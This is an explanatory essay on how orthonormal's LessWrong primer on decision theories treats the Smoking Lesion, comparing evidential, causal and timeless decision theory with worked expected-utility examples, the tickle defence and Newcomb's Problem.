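# The Smoking Lesion in orthonormal's "Decision Theories: A Less Wrong Primer"

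## What is the Smoking Lesion, and what does the primer say about it?

The Smoking Lesion is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent with given beliefs and goals ought to choose. Philosophers use it to distinguish two theories that agree about most everyday choices. Smoking and lung cancer are correlated, but smoking is harmless. A genetic lesion tends to make people smoke and, separately, tends to give them cancer. Among people with the lesion, smokers get cancer no more often than non-smokers, and the same is true among people without it. Should you smoke if you know all this but don't know whether you have the lesion?

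Whether you should smoke depends on what you want, so the usual statements of the problem also specify your preferences. In *Smoking lesion*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, you would rather smoke than not, whether or not you are going to get cancer. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Realistic Newcomb Problems*, adds that your preference for smoking is slight and your preference for avoiding cancer is strong. The problem needs both preferences because you would have nothing to decide if you did not care to smoke, and if you cared about it enormously, smoking might be the right choice under any decision theory.

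Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that you should choose the act with the highest expected utility given that you perform it. Utility measures how much you want an outcome, and expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. "Given that you perform it" means that you treat your own act as evidence. You suppose you have learned that you did it, and ask how good the world would then probably be. Learning that you smoke would be bad news, because smokers are more likely to have the lesion. So, at least on a simple reading, EDT implies that you should abstain.

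Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Smoking affects neither the lesion nor the cancer and only brings some enjoyment, so under CDT you should smoke. LessWrong's entry assigns both answers to "naive" versions of the two theories. The qualification matters because defenders of EDT have long denied that a careful evidential reasoner would abstain.

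Problems with the same structure as the Smoking Lesion are called Solomon's Problem. In one version, which the LessWrong user AlexMennen discusses in *Does Evidential Decision Theory really fail Solomon's Problem?*, King Solomon wants to sleep with another man's wife. Kings without charisma tend to have such affairs and also tend to lose their thrones, but the affairs don't cause the loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed timeless decision theory, prefers a version with chewing gum and throat abscesses.

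### Newcomb's Problem

The older puzzle behind all this is Newcomb's Problem. Omega, an alien that accurately predicts people's choices, shows you a clear box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Omega put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. A CDT agent reasons that the opaque box is already full or empty and that taking both boxes yields $1,000 more either way, so it takes both and leaves with $1,000. An EDT agent treats taking only the opaque box as strong evidence that it holds the million, so it does that and leaves with $1,000,000.

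In both the Smoking Lesion and Newcomb's Problem, your act is evidence about something it cannot cause, namely the lesion or Omega's prediction. But people disagree stubbornly about Newcomb's Problem. According to Schwarz, some philosophers therefore turned to medical cases like the Smoking Lesion, which they thought were more realistic and drew a clearer intuition.

### The primer's case against CDT

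On 13 March 2012, the pseudonymous writer orthonormal published *Decision Theories: A Less Wrong Primer* on LessWrong. The post is for forum members who could not see why decision theory came up so often there, and it assumes no background. Most of it is about causal decision theory (CDT), which orthonormal presents as the standard theory and then criticises.

The criticism begins with orthonormal's explanation that a CDT agent treats its decision as independent of the decisions others make at the same moment, so it assumes theirs would stay the same whichever way it chose. Often this is harmless. Suppose you would be happiest at the zoo with a friend, but would still rather be at the zoo alone than at home. Then you should go, because going "dominates" staying at home, meaning that it is better whatever your friend chooses.

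CDT runs into trouble when others can predict you, because their choices then vary with yours and the assumption is false. Orthonormal's first example is Newcomb's Problem, and the second is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each cooperate or defect. In the primer's version, both get 50 if both cooperate and 30 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 70 and the other gets 10. Defecting dominates, so a CDT agent defects even against an exact copy of itself, though it could prove that the copy will make the same choice. Both then get 30 instead of the 50 they would have had by cooperating.

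### Two sentences on EDT

The primer dismisses EDT in two sentences. Orthonormal writes that EDT takes one box in Newcomb's Problem, and so gets the million, but "gives the wrong answer" on the Smoking Lesion, a well-known single-player problem that the newer, "advanced" theories get right. Orthonormal adds that EDT is much harder to formalize than the other theories. An earlier version of the post made these points only in a footnote.

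The primer doesn't explain what the Smoking Lesion is, how EDT arrives at an answer to it, or why that answer is wrong. orthonormal remarks in passing that the problem "could really use a better framing", but doesn't say why. The reason may be that smoking really does cause cancer, and readers have to set that aside to follow the story. In the comments on *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT*, a LessWrong post about a related puzzle, someone explains to a confused reader that the set-up echoes the tobacco companies' old claim that a third factor, such as a gene, accounted for the correlation between smoking and cancer.

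A reader also can't reconstruct the missing argument from what orthonormal says about the advanced theories. The primer gives one sentence each to timeless (TDT), updateless (UDT) and ambient decision theory (ADT), and orthonormal admits that these sentences are massive oversimplifications. TDT, for instance, treats your ultimate decision as the cause of both your act and other agents' valid predictions of it. That is a helpful hint for Newcomb's Problem, but the Smoking Lesion contains no predictor, so readers have to work out for themselves what the hint implies there.

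RobertLumley asked in the comments why EDT must fail the problem, and added that "that link" was technically to the related Solomon's Problem. The link was apparently RobertLumley's own, to AlexMennen's post, not one orthonormal had supplied.

### The five criteria

In place of an account of the advanced theories, orthonormal lists what a better theory than CDT should do:

1. It should be at least as easy to formalize as CDT.
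2. Its answers should be at least as good as CDT's. In particular it should always be right in one-player games, and in zero-sum games for two (where one side's gain is the other's loss) it should do at least as well as a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone.
3. It should do better than CDT in the Prisoner's Dilemma, by securing mutual cooperation with some agents that would defect against a CDT agent. It should not cooperate with a partner who defects, and arguably it should defect against one who would cooperate regardless.
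4. It should take one box in Newcomb's Problem.
5. It should be reasonably simple, without a pile of special rules.

EDT does rather well on this list. It takes one box, as orthonormal says. In the post, orthonormal doesn't discuss EDT in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the primer's payoffs are enough to work out the easy cases. Against an exact copy, an EDT agent expects 50 given that it cooperates and 30 given that it defects, so it cooperates. If it is certain that its partner will defect, it compares 10 for cooperating with 30 for defecting, and defects. If it is certain that its partner will cooperate no matter what, it compares 50 with 70 and defects again. Also, orthonormal never calls EDT complicated or ad hoc.

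The remaining demands are that the theory give right answers in one-player games, where the Smoking Lesion is the only example, and that it be easy to formalize.

The complaint about formalizing EDT is hard to assess because orthonormal gives no reason for it in the post. EDT looks like the easier theory. Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* lists as one of EDT's advantages that it often makes expected utilities simpler and more intuitive to compute. Commenters under the primer raised a different difficulty, which is that EDT's answer depends on which group of agents you take yourself to belong to when you read the statistics, and none of them knew how to formalize that choice. This worry is fair, but it also casts doubt on whether EDT gives any definite answer to the Smoking Lesion, which is in tension with the claim that EDT gives the wrong one.

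The primer's case against EDT therefore rests mostly on the one-player problem, the Smoking Lesion. Four days after the primer, in *Suggestions for naming a class of decision theories*, orthonormal repeated that TDT, UDT and ADT meet the five conditions and that CDT and EDT do not, and wrote in the discussion that the most important condition was to out-perform CDT. EDT out-performs CDT in both examples the primer uses against CDT. Without the Smoking Lesion or a similar case, there would be little reason to exclude EDT from the candidates.

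Newcomb's Problem cannot give the primer grounds for rejecting EDT. David Lewis, a leading defender of CDT, used it in 1981 to charge that EDT recommends an irrational policy of "managing the news". In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) agree that EDT is flawed but think Lewis chose the wrong case, since several rival theories give the same verdict there as EDT does. The primer's author has even more reason to use a different case, because the primer requires one-boxing, and EDT one-boxes.

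It is also unclear what "right" means in the second criterion. orthonormal argues against CDT by comparing winnings. The agent's cousin Z takes one box and becomes a millionaire, so one can evidently do better than CDT. The same comparison in the Smoking Lesion favours the abstainers, who get cancer less often than the smokers. A defender of smoking has to reply that the abstainers had lucky genes rather than better judgment, and a CDT agent will say much the same about Z, whose box Omega had already filled. orthonormal does have the start of an answer, having remarked that Newcomb's Problem is a fair test because the payoff depends only on which act Omega foresees, not on the reasoning that leads to it. Cancer in the Smoking Lesion depends on a gene, whatever anyone does or foresees. But orthonormal never contrasts the two problems this way, and without that contrast the only standard for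 a right answer in a one-player game is that it should be no worse than CDT's.

### Sniffnoy's objection

A commenter, Sniffnoy, thought the primer had misdescribed the difference between the theories. orthonormal distinguishes CDT by its assumption that other agents' decisions are independent of one's own. But the Smoking Lesion involves no other agents, and CDT and EDT still disagree about what you should do. Sniffnoy pointed out that neither theory has a notion of "other agents"; both treat people and aliens as parts of the environment.

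Sniffnoy traced the error to one paragraph, in which orthonormal wrote that maximizing expected utility would be simple if there were no other agents: model the world, estimate how likely each consequence is if the agent does this or that, and pick the act with the best total. For Sniffnoy, the whole dispute is about what "if" means here. Cancer is more likely if it means "if I learn that I smoke", but not if it means "if I bring it about that I smoke". The theories therefore disagree even when there are no other agents, the case orthonormal had set aside as simple.

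In the reply, orthonormal agreed that EDT differs from CDT in the Smoking Lesion, but wrote that "EDT is clearly wrong to do so". orthonormal could not think of a one-player game that CDT gets wrong or in which CDT and TDT disagree, but conceded that these theories do not specify how to treat other agents and so should be regarded as classes of theories. For example, one CDT agent might treat another player as an uncertain part of its environment and guess at the odds, while a second might look for a Nash equilibrium, and the two could choose differently. The post now describes CDT as a class of theories.

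I don't think the concession answers the objection, which was about cases with nobody else in them. "Clearly" is also too strong for orthonormal's audience. In 2010, one commenter on an earlier LessWrong post, *The Smoking Lesion*, accepted that you should not smoke in the story. Another thought smoking was so obviously right that, if the problem really were like Newcomb's Problem, this would be a reason to take both boxes there.

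A better definition emerges further down the primer's comment thread. One reader asked whether the disagreement was over two kinds of independence. Two things are causally independent if neither affects the other, and probabilistically independent if learning about one gives you no information about the other. CDT permits the dominance argument whenever the act has no causal influence on the facts in question; perhaps the rival theories require more. orthonormal called this a valid way of looking at it.

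The distinction between causal and probabilistic dependence also covers the case that Sniffnoy raised. In ordinary decisions, the two occur together. A student who studies is more likely to pass, and studying is the cause, so EDT and CDT both favour studying. Smoking and the lesion are probabilistically dependent but causally independent, because smoking does not affect the gene. Another commenter made the same observation about the chewing-gum version, and added that surely everybody would still agree that chewing is the right choice.

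## How do evidential, causal and timeless decision theory reach their answers?

EDT and CDT both tell you to maximize expected utility. They differ over one term in the sum, the probability of an outcome "if" you act, which is the word Sniffnoy had picked out. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, sets the two rules side by side. In slightly different notation, they are:

- EDT: choose the act a with the highest Σ u(x) p(x | a)
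- CDT: choose the act a with the highest Σ u(x) p(x | do(a))

Here x is a possible outcome, u(x) is its utility, and Σ sums the products over all outcomes. The ordinary conditional probability p(x | a) is how likely x is once you learn that you did a. p(x | do(a)) is how likely x is if something from outside sets your act to a.

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who represents causes and effects as a diagram with an arrow from each variable to whatever it affects. If you see a wet sidewalk, you infer that it may have rained, but if you pour water on it yourself, you learn nothing about rain. To calculate the effects of pouring, you delete every arrow into "wet sidewalk" and set that variable to "wet", which is called an intervention, and then follow only the arrows out of it.

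The causal graph of the Smoking Lesion has one arrow from the lesion to smoking and another from the lesion to cancer. Intervening on smoking cuts the first arrow, so smoking is no longer evidence about the lesion, and the probability of the lesion stays what it was before you thought about smoking.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, some causal theorists, including David Lewis and Brian Skyrms, put the causal information into the states of the world instead of a diagram. You list the possible states that your act can't influence, work out how well the act does in each, and weight each result by how likely you think that state is. For problems like these, this method gives the same results as using diagrams.

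### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that half the population has the lesion, and that 90% of people with it smoke, compared with 10% of people without it. Whether or not they smoke, 80% of people with the lesion get cancer, as do 10% of people without it. Smoking is worth +10 to you, and cancer is worth −100.

An EDT agent starts with what its act would reveal. Of 1,000 people, 500 have the lesion, and 450 of these smoke. Of the 500 without it, 50 smoke. So 450 of the 500 smokers have the lesion, which is 90%, but only 50 of the 500 abstainers, which is 10%. From there:

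- Chance of cancer given smoking: 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 10% = 73%
- Chance of cancer given abstaining: 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 10% = 17%
- Expected utility of smoking: 10 − 0.73 × 100 = −63
- Expected utility of abstaining: 0 − 0.17 × 100 = −17

The EDT agent abstains. A CDT agent cuts the arrow from lesion to smoking, so its chance of having the lesion is 50% whatever it does:

- Chance of cancer either way: 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 10% = 45%
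- Expected utility of smoking: 10 − 0.45 × 100 = −35
- Expected utility of abstaining: 0 − 0.45 × 100 = −45

The CDT agent smokes. It expects 10 more utility from smoking than from not smoking, which is the value it places on smoking itself, and this difference would be the same however common the lesion was. The EDT agent's choice depends more on the numbers. It doesn't smoke, because smoking raises its estimate of the probability of cancer by 56 percentage points, but it would if it valued smoking at more than 56.

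The 73% figure is a valid statistic, and a life insurer who knew only that you smoke should use it. The dispute is over whether you should use it when deciding whether to smoke. A causal theorist can object that among people with the lesion, smokers average −70 and abstainers −80, while among people without it, smokers average 0 and abstainers −10. You already belong to one of these groups, and smoking is better by 10 in either.

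### Chewing gum instead of smoking

Yudkowsky avoids the smoking story because smoking does cause lung cancer. Psychologists have found that when an argument's premises imply something implausible, people often give the common-sense conclusion instead. He uses chewing gum and throat abscesses because few readers have any prior opinion about whether the two are linked.

In the gum version, one study reports that 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, against 10% of people who don't. Then a second study finds that most chewers carry a gene, CGTA, and breaks down the death rates:

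| | Chew gum | Don't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| With the gene | 89% die | 99% die |
| Without the gene | 8% die | 11% die |

Chewing lowers the risk in both rows, and a test-tube experiment shows why: saliva from chewing gum can kill the bacteria that form the abscesses. The researchers suppose that natural selection gave carriers a tendency to chew because it protects them. Chewers die more often only because so many of them are carriers. (The two studies don't quite fit together, since no mixture of 89% and 8% comes to 90%, and no mixture of 99% and 11% comes to 10%. The argument needs only that chewers die far more often overall.)

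This case is harder for EDT than the original because gum is medicine, whereas an abstainer in the original gives up only a pleasure. Suppose, using the same illustrative figures as before, that half the population has the gene and that 90% of carriers and 10% of non-carriers chew. A CDT agent then estimates its risk of death at 48.5% with gum and 55% without, so it chews. An EDT agent that conditions only on its act estimates 80.9% with gum and 19.8% without, so it refuses gum even though chewing would help it whether or not it has the gene. Defenders of EDT reply with the tickle defence, which holds that an agent that notices its urge to chew already has evidence that it carries the gene and learns nothing more from chewing.

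### Nozick's challenge and the precommitment test

If the gum case shows that you should ignore what your act indicates but does not cause, it seems to show that you should also take both boxes in Newcomb's Problem. Robert Nozick, who introduced that problem to philosophers in 1969 and thought one should take both boxes, asked one-boxers why they follow dominance in the medical cases but not with the boxes. Most two-boxers think there is no relevant difference. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper wrote in 1978 that Newcomb's Problem has the same structure as the case of King Solomon.

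Nozick was more careful, granting that the right choice is less clear in Newcomb's Problem. He added that anyone who presses the analogy must also explain why, if the two cases are alike, only one of them seems clear.

Yudkowsky's preliminary answer is a test that distinguishes the two problems even by CDT's own standards. Consider a CDT agent that can make resolutions it will carry out without ever reconsidering. Before the Predictor examines it, the agent should resolve to take one box, because the resolution causes the Predictor to put in the million. It may later wish it could take both boxes, but it will be rich. The agent should not resolve to avoid chewing gum, because that resolution would have no effect on its gene and it would lose the protection that gum provides.

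A resolution wouldn't affect the gene however early you made it, because nothing assigns genes by examining people's resolutions. So I don't think timing explains the test's result, even though the resolution comes after the gene and before the prediction.

Causal theorists have a better reply, which is that resolving to take one box is different from choosing to take it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a position on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, but irrational to take one box when the time comes. Someone who holds this position can accept everything the precommitment test shows. To defend one-boxing by an agent that never resolved to do it, Yudkowsky needs to explain what varies with the choice itself.

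### How timeless decision theory works

The account starts with two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, that are about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected both down to the transistors and trust them, but you haven't done the multiplication. A reliable source tells you that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, so you give each number a 50% chance of appearing on each calculator. You give almost no chance to the two screens disagreeing.

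An ordinary causal diagram represents this case poorly. No signal passes between the machines, and you already know their physical state completely, so the diagram implies that your remaining uncertainty about one screen is independent of your uncertainty about the other. A mismatch would then be as likely as a match. Yudkowsky therefore adds a variable for the result of the multiplication, with an arrow to each screen. The variable represents your uncertainty about the arithmetic, and he warns against reading it as a claim that numbers physically move electrons.

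In TDT, you likewise represent your choice as the output of the computation that your deliberation carries out. Suppose that Andy is a mind running on a computer. The Predictor copies Andy at 7 am, runs the copy to see which boxes it takes, and fills the opaque box accordingly. Andy chooses at 8 am. Like the two calculators, Andy and the copy run the same computation, so the diagram has one variable for its output, with arrows to Andy's act and to the copy's. The primer's single sentence on TDT summarizes this diagram.

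A TDT agent then decides as follows:

1. Take one of the possible outputs and suppose that the computation returns it.
2. Adjust everything that depends on that output, wherever the computation runs, and leave everything else alone.
3. Work out the expected utility of the world that results.
4. Do the same for the other outputs, and return the best one.

Yudkowsky describes this procedure only informally, postponing the formal algorithm because he wants to add further steps, but the core is enough for Newcomb's Problem. If the output is "one box", the copy also takes one box, and Andy finds the million. If it is "both boxes", the opaque box is empty. Andy therefore takes one box. A CDT agent imagines taking one box while an exact copy of its reasoning takes two. Yudkowsky compares this to imagining that 678 × 987 has one answer in Mongolia and another on Neptune.

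The gum case contains no Predictor and no copies, so it isn't obvious that the extra variable matters there. If everyone reasoned by CDT, everyone would also chew as soon as the second study came out, and chewing would no longer be evidence of the gene. To preserve the correlation, Yudkowsky has to invent a population in which people without the gene are evidential reasoners, who avoid gum, and people with the gene run a different decision procedure, X, whose output is "chew". A man called Louie has to decide whether to chew.

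In Louie's diagram, one arrow runs from the gene to throat abscesses, and another runs from the gene to the act because the gene determines which procedure a person runs. The outputs of the two procedures also have arrows to the act. There is no arrow between the gene and the outputs in either direction. The gene can't change what a given procedure returns, any more than it can change the product of 678 and 987.

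Suppose that X returned "avoid gum". Every carrier would then avoid gum, the same number of people would carry the gene, and more of them would get abscesses. "Chew" is the better output, so a TDT agent chews. An evidential reasoner who thinks "if only I avoided gum, I would probably not have the gene" repeats the calculator mistake by imagining that one carrier decides differently while all the others, who run the same procedure, keep chewing. Yudkowsky's full answer to Nozick is therefore that the prediction varies with the output of your reasoning but the gene does not.

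Yudkowsky concedes that observation can't settle which theory is right, because the theories disagree about decisions that the agent doesn't make, but he offers a suggestive experiment. Suppose that abscesses are merely uncomfortable and that each day brings a fresh risk of one. An evidential reasoner without the gene avoids gum because it associates chewing with the high rate of abscesses among chewers. If it tried gum for a few months, it would find that its own rate was the low one of non-carriers who chew. This is awkward for EDT, but it doesn't favor TDT over CDT, because a CDT agent also expects gum to help.

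In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) restate the result using an agent that chooses the best output of its decision function. When the agent compares possible outputs, it imagines changes only in things that depend on the output, a relation they call subjunctive dependence. A reliable predictor's forecast depends on the output, so the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem. It smokes in the Smoking Lesion because cancer doesn't depend on the output.

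### What if the lesion works through your reasoning?

The usual statements of the Smoking Lesion don't always specify how the lesion makes people smoke. People mostly smoke because they decide to, so the lesion presumably affects their deliberation somewhere. If TDT's answer required the lesion to bypass deliberation, it would apply only to a rather odd version of the problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares work through a version in which the lesion acts on desire. People with the lesion love smoking, which is worth $1,000 to them, and those without it slightly dislike smoking. Surviving is worth $1,000,000, and cancer kills 99% of people with the lesion and 1% of people without. Different desires mean different decision functions, so the lesion determines which function you run, and you can't tell which by introspection. The smoking-lovers' function controls your act only if you have the lesion,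 which has probability p, so returning "smoke" rather than "refrain" adds p × $1,000 in expected value. Since p is the same for both outputs, the agent smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares still call the problem "badly confused", partly because the agent has to choose without knowing what it wants.

The lesion might instead affect your decision rule. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026), the statistician Radford Neal distinguishes this version from the one about desire and argues that a functional decision theorist should smoke in both. He explains that a different output from your decision function wouldn't change your lesion, and that whatever it might change about other people who share that function is irrelevant to you. Neal defends CDT, so he is conceding this point to a rival theory.

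In a harder version, an arrow runs directly from the lesion to the output, as if everyone ran one procedure and the lesion pushed its result towards "smoke". TDT's answer then depends on how its wording is read. Yudkowsky describes TDT as evaluating expected utility "conditional upon" the output. If an agent conditions in the ordinary way, the output "smoke" becomes evidence of the lesion. In the illustrative example, the agent would again get −63 for smoking and −17 for abstaining, and would abstain like an EDT agent. If it instead intervenes on the output, as the 2017 formula explicitly requires, it cuts the new arrow, gets −35 for smoking and −45 for abstaining, and smokes.

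Yudkowsky's own diagram does not show this difference because no arrow leads into the output. He could reply that a procedure whose output the lesion has altered is a different procedure, so the lesion again determines which one the agent runs. That seems right, but the agent must then be careful about what it supposes. "The procedure I am running, whichever it is, returns 'smoke'" is evidence about the lesion because it bears on which procedure that is, while "Procedure X returns 'smoke'" is not. So TDT can allow the lesion to act through the agent's reasoning, provided that the agent reasons about the output of a particular procedure or cuts the arrows leading into it.

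The answer would change if the arrow ran the other way, so that the lesion depended on the output of the agent's deliberation. Suppose a surgeon forecasts people's reasoning and implants the lesion in 90% of those whose deliberation would end in smoking and in 10% of the rest. A TDT agent calculates −63 for smoking and −17 for abstaining, so it abstains. This is the right choice, because the case is Newcomb's Problem with a surgeon in place of the Predictor.

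The gum story comes close to this. In Yudkowsky's telling, evidential reasoning had led carriers of the gene to avoid gum, which harmed them, so a mutation that gave carriers procedure X spread. Natural selection responded to X's output, a little as a predictor would. But that output affected which procedure carriers came to run, not who carried the gene, so a TDT agent should still chew.

Newcomb's Problem can also turn into something like the Smoking Lesion. Neal describes a Predictor that never models anyone's reasoning. It sorts people into categories, such as by age or school grades, and predicts from how earlier members of each category chose. If functional decision theorists take both boxes against this Predictor, their theory loses its advantage over CDT in that case. If they take one box, they have to suppose that past participants would have chosen differently had their own decision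 been different, which Neal calls "a rather extravagant hypothetical". At the other extreme, the Predictor might simulate you in full. Neal argues that if a simulated mind is conscious, you can't tell whether you are the simulation, so even a CDT agent should take one box. On this view, functional decision theory has an advantage only against predictors between these extremes, if there are any.

I think this narrows the answer to Nozick but doesn't refute it. "Newcomb's Problem" covers both predictors that depend on your reasoning and predictors that don't, and TDT gives a reason to one-box only against the first kind. The two may be hard to tell apart. Pearl showed how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence, and that this is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Levinstein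 and Soares (2020) rely on the same notion in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. The lack of a method hardly matters for an ordinary gene, because nobody thinks that your genes depend on how you reason about gum. It matters for a Predictor that works from statistics about people like you, because you may not be able to tell whether you should leave the $1,000 behind.

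## Must an evidential decision-maker refuse to smoke?

According to the tickle defence, mentioned earlier with the chewing gum, an evidential decision-maker need not refuse to smoke if the lesion makes people smoke only by giving them a craving they can notice (the "tickle"). Whether you have the craving is then your evidence about the lesion, and your choice adds nothing to it. The craving "screens off" the act from the lesion. Schwarz, in *Realistic Newcomb Problems*, calls this the standard response to the case and reports that the philosopher Arif Ahmed endorses it.

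In the worked example, suppose you notice the craving and conclude that you have a 90% chance of having the lesion. Your chance of cancer is then 73% whether or not you smoke, so smoking has an expected utility of −63 and abstaining −73. If the craving were weaker evidence and you put the chance of the lesion at 60%, the expected utilities would be −42 and −52. Smoking's expected utility is higher by 10 at any probability of the lesion, the same margin as under CDT. You are still following EDT and treating your act as evidence, but once you have taken the craving into account, the act is not evidence about whether you will get cancer.

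### How good does your introspection have to be?

People don't always know what they want, or how much, so smoking can still be slight evidence that they have the lesion, but not enough to change the decision. The LessWrong post *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT* accepts the tickle defence for this case, but it concedes too much in saying that the objection to EDT returns if you can't introspect perfectly.

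Let s be the probability that you have the lesion given everything you know about your desires and that you smoke, and let a be the probability given the same knowledge and that you abstain. With the payoffs and cancer rates of the worked example:

- Expected utility of smoking: 10 − 100 × (0.1 + 0.7s) = −70s
- Expected utility of abstaining: −100 × (0.1 + 0.7a) = −10 − 70a

Abstaining is better only if s − a is more than 1/7, or about 14 percentage points. If someone would put the probability of the lesion at 90% after smoking and 80% after abstaining, the expected utilities are −63 for smoking and −66 for abstaining, so EDT recommends smoking. If abstaining would lower the probability to 70%, its expected utility rises to −59, and EDT recommends abstaining. In the original calculation, which ignored the craving, s − a was 80 percentage points.

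So the defence can work even when the agent's self-knowledge is fairly poor, but only up to a limit. That limit is tighter when the pleasure is smaller or the disease is worse. If smoking were worth 1 instead of 10, a gap of a point and a half would be enough to make an EDT agent abstain.

### The argument under the primer

Among people with the lesion, smokers and abstainers get cancer equally often. In the comments on *Decision Theories*, RobertLumley asked why EDT is not allowed to use those probabilities, a question already close to the tickle defence.

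EDT can use the cancer rates with and without the lesion, and the naive calculation does. But you don't know whether you have the lesion, so EDT weights the two rates by how likely the lesion is given your act, and those weights differ between smoking and abstaining. One commenter proposed using the same weights for both acts, in which case you can compare the acts without knowing the weights. This is the causal theorists' method of listing the states that your act can't influence. The commenter was also inclined to take both boxes in Newcomb's Problem, at least if the prediction came from genes or an old school psychology test.

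orthonormal answered RobertLumley with the difficulty of formalizing your reference class, the group whose statistics you apply to yourself. If you count yourself simply as a person, smoking raises your chance of having the lesion from 10% to 90%. If you count yourself as a person with a noticeable craving, it may not raise it at all. And if you count yourself as an EDT agent with exactly your beliefs and desires, then everyone in your class presumably makes the same choice, and there is no second group to compare them with.

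A defender of EDT can reply that the theory does specify the class, because an agent should condition on everything it knows and so use the narrowest group it can identify. But nobody has collected statistics on that group, so the agent has to extrapolate from broader ones, and EDT contains no rule for doing this. CDT has a similar gap, since a causal agent must also decide whose recovery rates apply to it before it takes a medicine. This is easy to miss in the Smoking Lesion because smoking is worth 10 more than abstaining in every class.

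Later in the thread, Dmytry argued that an EDT agent with enough information would smoke, because it could learn from evidence that the lesion comes before smoking and causes it, then control for the lesion when comparing its options. Another commenter objected that if you saw a stranger decide to smoke, you would think the stranger more likely to have the lesion, and that the same logic should apply to you. Dmytry agreed about the belief but thought it a mistake to abstain in order to avoid having it. The commenter replied that, without further information, an agent can't trust its decision to "outsmart the lesion". Dmytry then partly conceded, deciding that EDT as usually defined was too naive to process evidence about causes. That concession was probably unnecessary, since learning how the lesion works can change the probabilities you feed into EDT.

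The commenter twanvl settled most of this by asking what the lesion acts on:

- If it changes how much you enjoy smoking, you know your own tastes, so your choice is no further evidence and you can smoke. This is the tickle defence.
- If it makes only irrational people smoke, it doesn't apply to you, and you can smoke.
- If it makes you likelier to adopt a decision theory that recommends smoking, you should use one that doesn't.

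The last piece of advice works only for someone who doesn't yet know which theory they follow. Suppose everyone with the lesion follows CDT and everyone without it follows EDT. An EDT agent that knows its own theory then knows it doesn't have the lesion. It expects 0 from smoking and −10 from abstaining, so it smokes. But the CDT agents smoke too, so the original correlation between smoking and the lesion disappears.

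### Eells's extension and what it costs

The philosopher Ellery Eells wanted a defence that would work even without a distinct craving. In his version, the meta-tickle defence, the agent treats its own tentative decision as evidence and then decides again. Whatever pushes people towards smoking should influence their tentative decision, which an agent can notice before it acts.

In the worked example, the agent first runs the naive calculation and leans towards abstaining. Suppose this leaning provides all the evidence that the act would have, so the agent now puts the probability of the lesion at 10% whatever it goes on to do. Smoking is then worth −7 and abstaining −17, so the agent changes its mind. If the change of mind is itself new evidence, the agent updates and calculates again until its decision stops changing, which is not guaranteed to happen.

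In Newcomb's Problem, an agent following the same steps leans towards taking one box, concludes that the million is almost certainly there, and notices that taking both boxes would then bring $1,000 more. Eells held that an EDT agent who reasons this way takes both boxes. Philosophers who think two-boxing is rational can welcome this result. But orthonormal's criteria include one-boxing, so for orthonormal this reasoning fixes EDT's answer to the Smoking Lesion only by making EDT fail Newcomb's Problem.

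Philosophers still disagree about whether the repair works even on its own terms. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, recounts that critics such as Lewis and Skyrms thought it had failed. Later, in what he describes as a modest proposal, Simon Huttegger modelled deliberation as a process that unfolds over time. He argued in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that, on an adequate account of rational deliberation, introspection can break the correlation between act and state. Khan extended the model to unstable problems, in which leaning towards either option gives you a reason to prefer the other. In Death in Damascus, for example, Death has predicted which city you will flee to and is waiting there. Khan shows that, on a plausible account of what the agent notices about itself, the deliberation gives no resolute answer.

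### Is one-boxing the same mistake as not smoking?

orthonormal had a second point for RobertLumley. The explanations of why EDT takes one box seem "isomorphic" to the explanations of why it doesn't smoke, meaning that they have the same structure, so a basic version of EDT must get one case or the other wrong.

Two kinds of EDT agent fit this description. An agent that looks only at population statistics takes one box but doesn't smoke, while Eells's agent smokes but takes both boxes. Whether an agent that uses the ordinary tickle defence also fits depends on whether anything it knows about itself screens off its choice of boxes from the prediction, as the craving screens off smoking from the lesion.

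If a Predictor simulates your reasoning, nothing you know about yourself before choosing stops your choice from being evidence of its prediction. Your desires don't, because one-boxers and two-boxers both want the money. Knowing which way you are leaning doesn't either, because the simulation includes any last-minute change of mind, such as leaning towards one box and then taking both. This is also a reason to doubt that Eells's agent should end up with both boxes here, since its first leaning is good evidence of a full box only if it sticks to it. *What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?*, a LessWrong post in defence of EDT, similarly argues that in the Prisoner's Dilemma, whatever your reasons for cooperating, your copy has the same reasons and does the same thing.

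In Newcomb's Problem, EDT recommends taking one box whenever doing so raises the probability of the million by more than $1,000/$1,000,000, or a tenth of a percentage point. In the Smoking Lesion the threshold was about 14 points. If an agent has decent but imperfect self-knowledge, its choice can therefore easily be too weak as evidence for EDT to recommend against smoking, but still far stronger than is needed for EDT to recommend one box.

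So the isomorphism fails when the Predictor simulates you, but it holds for some other predictors. A commenter objected to the remark in *Decision Theories* that Newcomb's Problem would look much the same with a Predictor that was right 90% of the time. The commenter argued that you should take both boxes if the Predictor relies on psychological tests you took in childhood, but only one if it simulates you perfectly and then adds random noise. orthonormal agreed and softened the wording of the post.

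An EDT agent that remembers its test results agrees with the commenter and takes both boxes, because once it knows the results, its choice gives it no further evidence about Omega's prediction. An agent that knows only that Omega is right 90% of the time, whichever choice people make, expects $900,000 from taking one box and $101,000 from taking both, so it takes one. It would switch only if it learned so much about its childhood self that its choice changed the probability of the million by less than a tenth of a percentage point. For anyone who thinks two-boxing is right in the childhood-test case, that case is a better counterexample to EDT than the Smoking Lesion.

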